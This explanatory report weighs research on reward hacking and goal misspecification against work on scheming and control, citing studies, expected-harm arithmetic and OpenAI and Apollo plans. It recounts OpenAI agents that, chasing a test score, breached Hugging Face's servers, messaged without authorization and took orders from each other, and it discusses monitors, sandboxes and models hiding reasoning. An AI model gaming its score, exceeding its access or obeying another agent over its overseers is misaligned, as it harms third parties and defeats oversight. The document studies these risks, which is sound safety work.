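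One possible approach is to teach models how good and bad checking differ, so that they behave as they would under better checking than anyone can currently provide. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with a description of the evaluation. Inoculation tries to keep flawed feedback from shaping later behavior, whereas this method tries to use that feedback by teaching the model how it relates to what people want. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments, and the method would still need some examples of good checking to generalize from.

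## How research priorities have been argued

Researchers who spend a year building better graders can't spend that year on keeping a more powerful system under control. Hägele and colleagues give a reason to put more of the effort into flawed objectives. Their argument has four steps:

1. When capable models fail on long and difficult tasks, their failures are mostly inconsistent.
2. A system that steadily pursued a goal nobody had trained would fail consistently, so such systems are less likely than the usual argument assumes.
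3. Greater capability does not repair a badly chosen training goal, so the danger from misspecification remains.
4. Research on reward hacking and goal misspecification therefore becomes more important relative to "aligning and constraining a perfect optimizer".

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues object only to focusing "primarily" on the perfect optimizer. In the paper's ethics statement, they also recommend a greater focus on preventing unpredictable accidents. Inconsistent failures directly support that advice because they are the kind of accident it aims to prevent, but they support work on misspecification only indirectly, by making a competing problem look less urgent.

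Critics dispute whether inconsistent mistakes on exams and coding tasks reveal anything about an AI system's goals. Even if the mistakes do, it is unclear how much research priorities should change.

### What each kind of research covers

Researchers who work on flawed objectives try to bring the proxy objective closer to the intended goal. They look for loopholes in tests, build graders that are harder to fool, and study how to stop a model from exploiting the loopholes they miss. For the agent that repairs billing software, they might add hidden tests that it cannot recognize.

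Research on aligning and constraining a perfect optimizer assumes a system that would pursue any goal very effectively. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. Motivation control has to prevent rogue behavior even on "dangerous inputs", Carlsmith's term for situations where the AI could get away with it. For the billing agent, this would mean leaving the company's passwords alone even if nobody could catch it taking them, while controlling its options would mean keeping the passwords out of its reach.

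Efforts to prevent rogue behavior can also run into the problem of misspecification. Carlsmith's plan for controlling AI motivations begins with getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no opportunity to go rogue. If developers do that by rewarding obedience, they need a reward that reflects what the instructions mean.

### Relative and absolute weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed objective and an untrained goal each have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious failure. The evidence on inconsistent errors then persuades everyone to halve the second figure to 5 percent. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives the expected harm:

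| Harm from an untrained goal | Probability of untrained-goal failure | Expected harm, flawed objective | Expected harm, untrained goal | Share from flawed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as from a flawed objective | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Same as from a flawed objective | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Ten times as great | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Ten times as great | 5% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% |

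Halving the probability of untrained goals doubles the weight of flawed objectives relative to them, however much harm each would do. The absolute weight of flawed objectives stays at 0.10, because nobody has learned anything new about them. If untrained goals do ten times as much harm, they still account for most of the expected harm after the halving, and their probability would have to fall to 1 percent for the two weights to be equal.

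So the claim about relative importance can be true even if untrained goals still deserve most of the effort. It matters most to someone dividing a fixed budget, but it gives no reason to spend more on misspecification than last year when that decision is made independently of what else gets funded.

Nobody has measured how the harm from AI systems with their own goals compares with the harm from flawed objectives. A system with its own goal might resist correction, which would make the harm much greater. But failures caused by flawed objectives aren't always mild. The attack on Hugging Face began with agents trying to pass a test.

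### Tractability and neglectedness

The size of a danger does not settle where the next researcher should work. Charitable funders often also consider tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring, and neglectedness, or how few people already work on the problem. Let $p$ be the probability of the failure, $h$ its harm, $t$ the fraction of the danger that doubling the research effort would remove, and $n$ the number of people now working on it. Then roughly

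$$\text{value of one more researcher} \approx \frac{p\,h\,t}{n}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people work on flawed objectives, where a failure does 100,000 units of harm and doubling the number of researchers would remove 30 percent of the danger. If the probability of failure, $p$, is 10 percent, one more researcher prevents about 3 units of harm. Suppose also that 500 people work on untrained goals, where a failure does a million units of harm but doubling the number of researchers would remove only 2 percent of the danger. One more researcher there prevents 4 units if $p$ is 10 percent and 2 units if it is 5 percent.

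In this example, halving the probability changes which program should get the next researcher. If doubling the effort on untrained goals would remove 4 percent of the danger instead of 2, its value would be 8 before the halving and 4 after, and untrained goals would come first in both cases. Evidence like that of Hägele and colleagues can therefore change the order only when the two programs were already fairly close in value.

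Reward hacking also varies too much to have a single value of $t$ or $n$. In software, hidden tests catch many hacks and companies could lose customers over them, so the work is tractable but not very neglected. In research reports, companies have less reason to fix what their customers can't see, and nobody has a reliable second score to check the first against. Someone persuaded by the argument would still have to choose between them, and work on research reports is probably more neglected but harder.

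### Where the other views disagree

People who think AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable don't accept that inconsistent errors make untrained goals less likely. They expect the probability of an untrained goal, $p$, to rise as systems learn to finish longer jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the harm from such a goal to include human extinction. If extinction made that harm a thousand times worse than the harm from a flawed objective, $p$ would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.01 percent for the two dangers to be equal, so halving it would hardly change the comparison.

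Greenblatt's observations support much the same priority as Hägele and colleagues recommend, without relying on the first step of their argument. If models commonly seek the appearance of success, as the ones he observed did, their failures on hard-to-check tasks may be less random than the study's exams suggest, and flawed grading is a danger even if models rarely develop goals they weren't trained to have.

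Supporters of the engineering view can accept that failures are mostly inconsistent and still reject the conclusion. They may argue that if 70 of every 100 failures are accidents, work should start with backups, access limits and better checks. But a count of failures doesn't measure how much harm each one does, and companies already have strong reasons to prevent accidents that everyone notices. The recommendation in the ethics statement is still easier to derive from the study's measurements than the one in the abstract.

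The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers find a fault such as metal fatigue, require inspections for it and move on to the next. They also test for problems before a crash happens. On this view, a separate research program on perfect optimizers would be like studying how to stop flying saucers from crashing before anyone has built one.

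Astral Codex Ten replies with a story in which slow, dim demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength, and one of them isn't worried about a revolt. Their corrections have removed every fault they could see but give them no reason to expect loyalty once he is stronger than they are. The analogy with aviation fails for a system that can model the people correcting it, because an aircraft doesn't learn which faults its inspectors punish. The analogy works much better for an agent that deletes a file by mistake.

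Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineering leads back to questions of basic science. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system and specifies the conditions in which it will operate. Before July, few people would have put Hugging Face's servers inside the boundary of OpenAI's test system, yet the agents reached them. Engineers also usually concentrate on harm from intended use and set attacks aside, but an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions during its intended use doesn't fit either category well.

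### When fixing the objective is not enough

Shah and colleagues object that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct specification. They rewarded one agent for chopping trees in a small simulated forest. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to leave enough for the forest to regrow. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut fewer. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

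The reward was correct throughout. This example fits poorly with the expectation that $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ will shrink as models improve, because the agent's growing skill caused the failure. More training eventually corrected it, but only where the trees could grow back.

Better training can prevent some of these failures. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. As with the coin in CoinRun, the researchers had to know which situation was missing from training.

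Bengio and colleagues object more broadly that either goal misspecification or goal misgeneralization alone could cause people to lose control of AI. A powerful system may find and exploit even a small ambiguity in its goal, and misgeneralization could still occur if the goal were specified perfectly.

If the two faults are independent and have probabilities $p_s$ and $p_u$, the chance of at least one is

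$$1-(1-p_s)(1-p_u).$$

With $p_s = 0.10$ and $p_u = 0.05$, this is 14.5 percent. Eliminating misspecification would leave 5 percent, and eliminating untrained goals would leave 10 percent. If both faults are equally harmful, misspecification is still the better place to start, so the objection does not refute the claim about relative importance, but it does show that neither program is sufficient alone. Getting the total below 1 percent requires reducing both probabilities below 1 percent, however the research money is initially divided.

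Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" rather than choosing between the two faults. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals in the world. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a harm would be extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is. Indirect evidence that AI systems are less likely to develop goals they weren't trained to have will not much reassure someone who accepts that principle.

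The two programs share many methods, and one could also object that this makes ranking them pointless. Changing the training environment can close a loophole in a reward and also stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may detect a plan to cheat or a plan to steal passwords. This overlap is a good reason to fund shared methods first, but some choices remain because hidden tests do little against a system that behaves well whenever it might be checked, and a secure sandbox does not stop a model from writing a misleading research report.

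### What OpenAI and Apollo Research say they prioritize

OpenAI raised a similar concern about reward hacking, but did so after its own agents had persistently pursued a score for days. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, the company calls agents' attempts to cheat "a primary driver" of the attack. It lists three other contributing patterns: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

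OpenAI's stated plans for alignment training follow from that list. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. During the attack, one agent recognized that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorization. OpenAI is also working to keep agents within their original task and permissions during long jobs.

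A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding hacks, to have both agents and people check training data, and to penalize models that exploit their test environments. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide it from monitors. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models.

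OpenAI also gives high priority to constraining its models. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once a model has broader access. It believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

Apollo Research puts untrained goals first. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on October 1, the organization concentrates on whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. It says developers must be able to make four claims confidently to continue safely:

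- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Someone would detect reasoning about it.

The claim about incentives and research on misspecification both concern what training rewards. An organization that worries mainly about scheming therefore needs some of the work that Hägele and colleagues want to promote.

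### Plans and evidence of effort

These are statements of intention, and OpenAI made its own under pressure from a public incident. Sacrifices a company has already made are better evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let some of this work resume after checking it. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behavior and its safeguards.

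The attack was only one reason for the delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The delays therefore can't show how much OpenAI would give up to deal with reward hacking alone.

Monitoring requires continuing resources. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff advised letting the test continue. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight from that incident, so the next one may be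 harder to detect.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. The monitoring would add 1 percent to the total cost if that share were 5 percent, and 10 percent if it were 50 percent.

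OpenAI also reports that Astra had to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. By November, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards. Both decisions could reflect concern about flawed objectives, goals the model wasn't trained to have, or plain unreliability.

OpenAI has quantified the burden of monitoring and delay, which belong mostly to the constraining side of the contrast. It describes its work on better graders and repaired training tasks as in progress, without saying how many people or how much computing that work involves. It may be devoting substantial resources there too, but outsiders can see a delayed model much more easily than a corrected reward.
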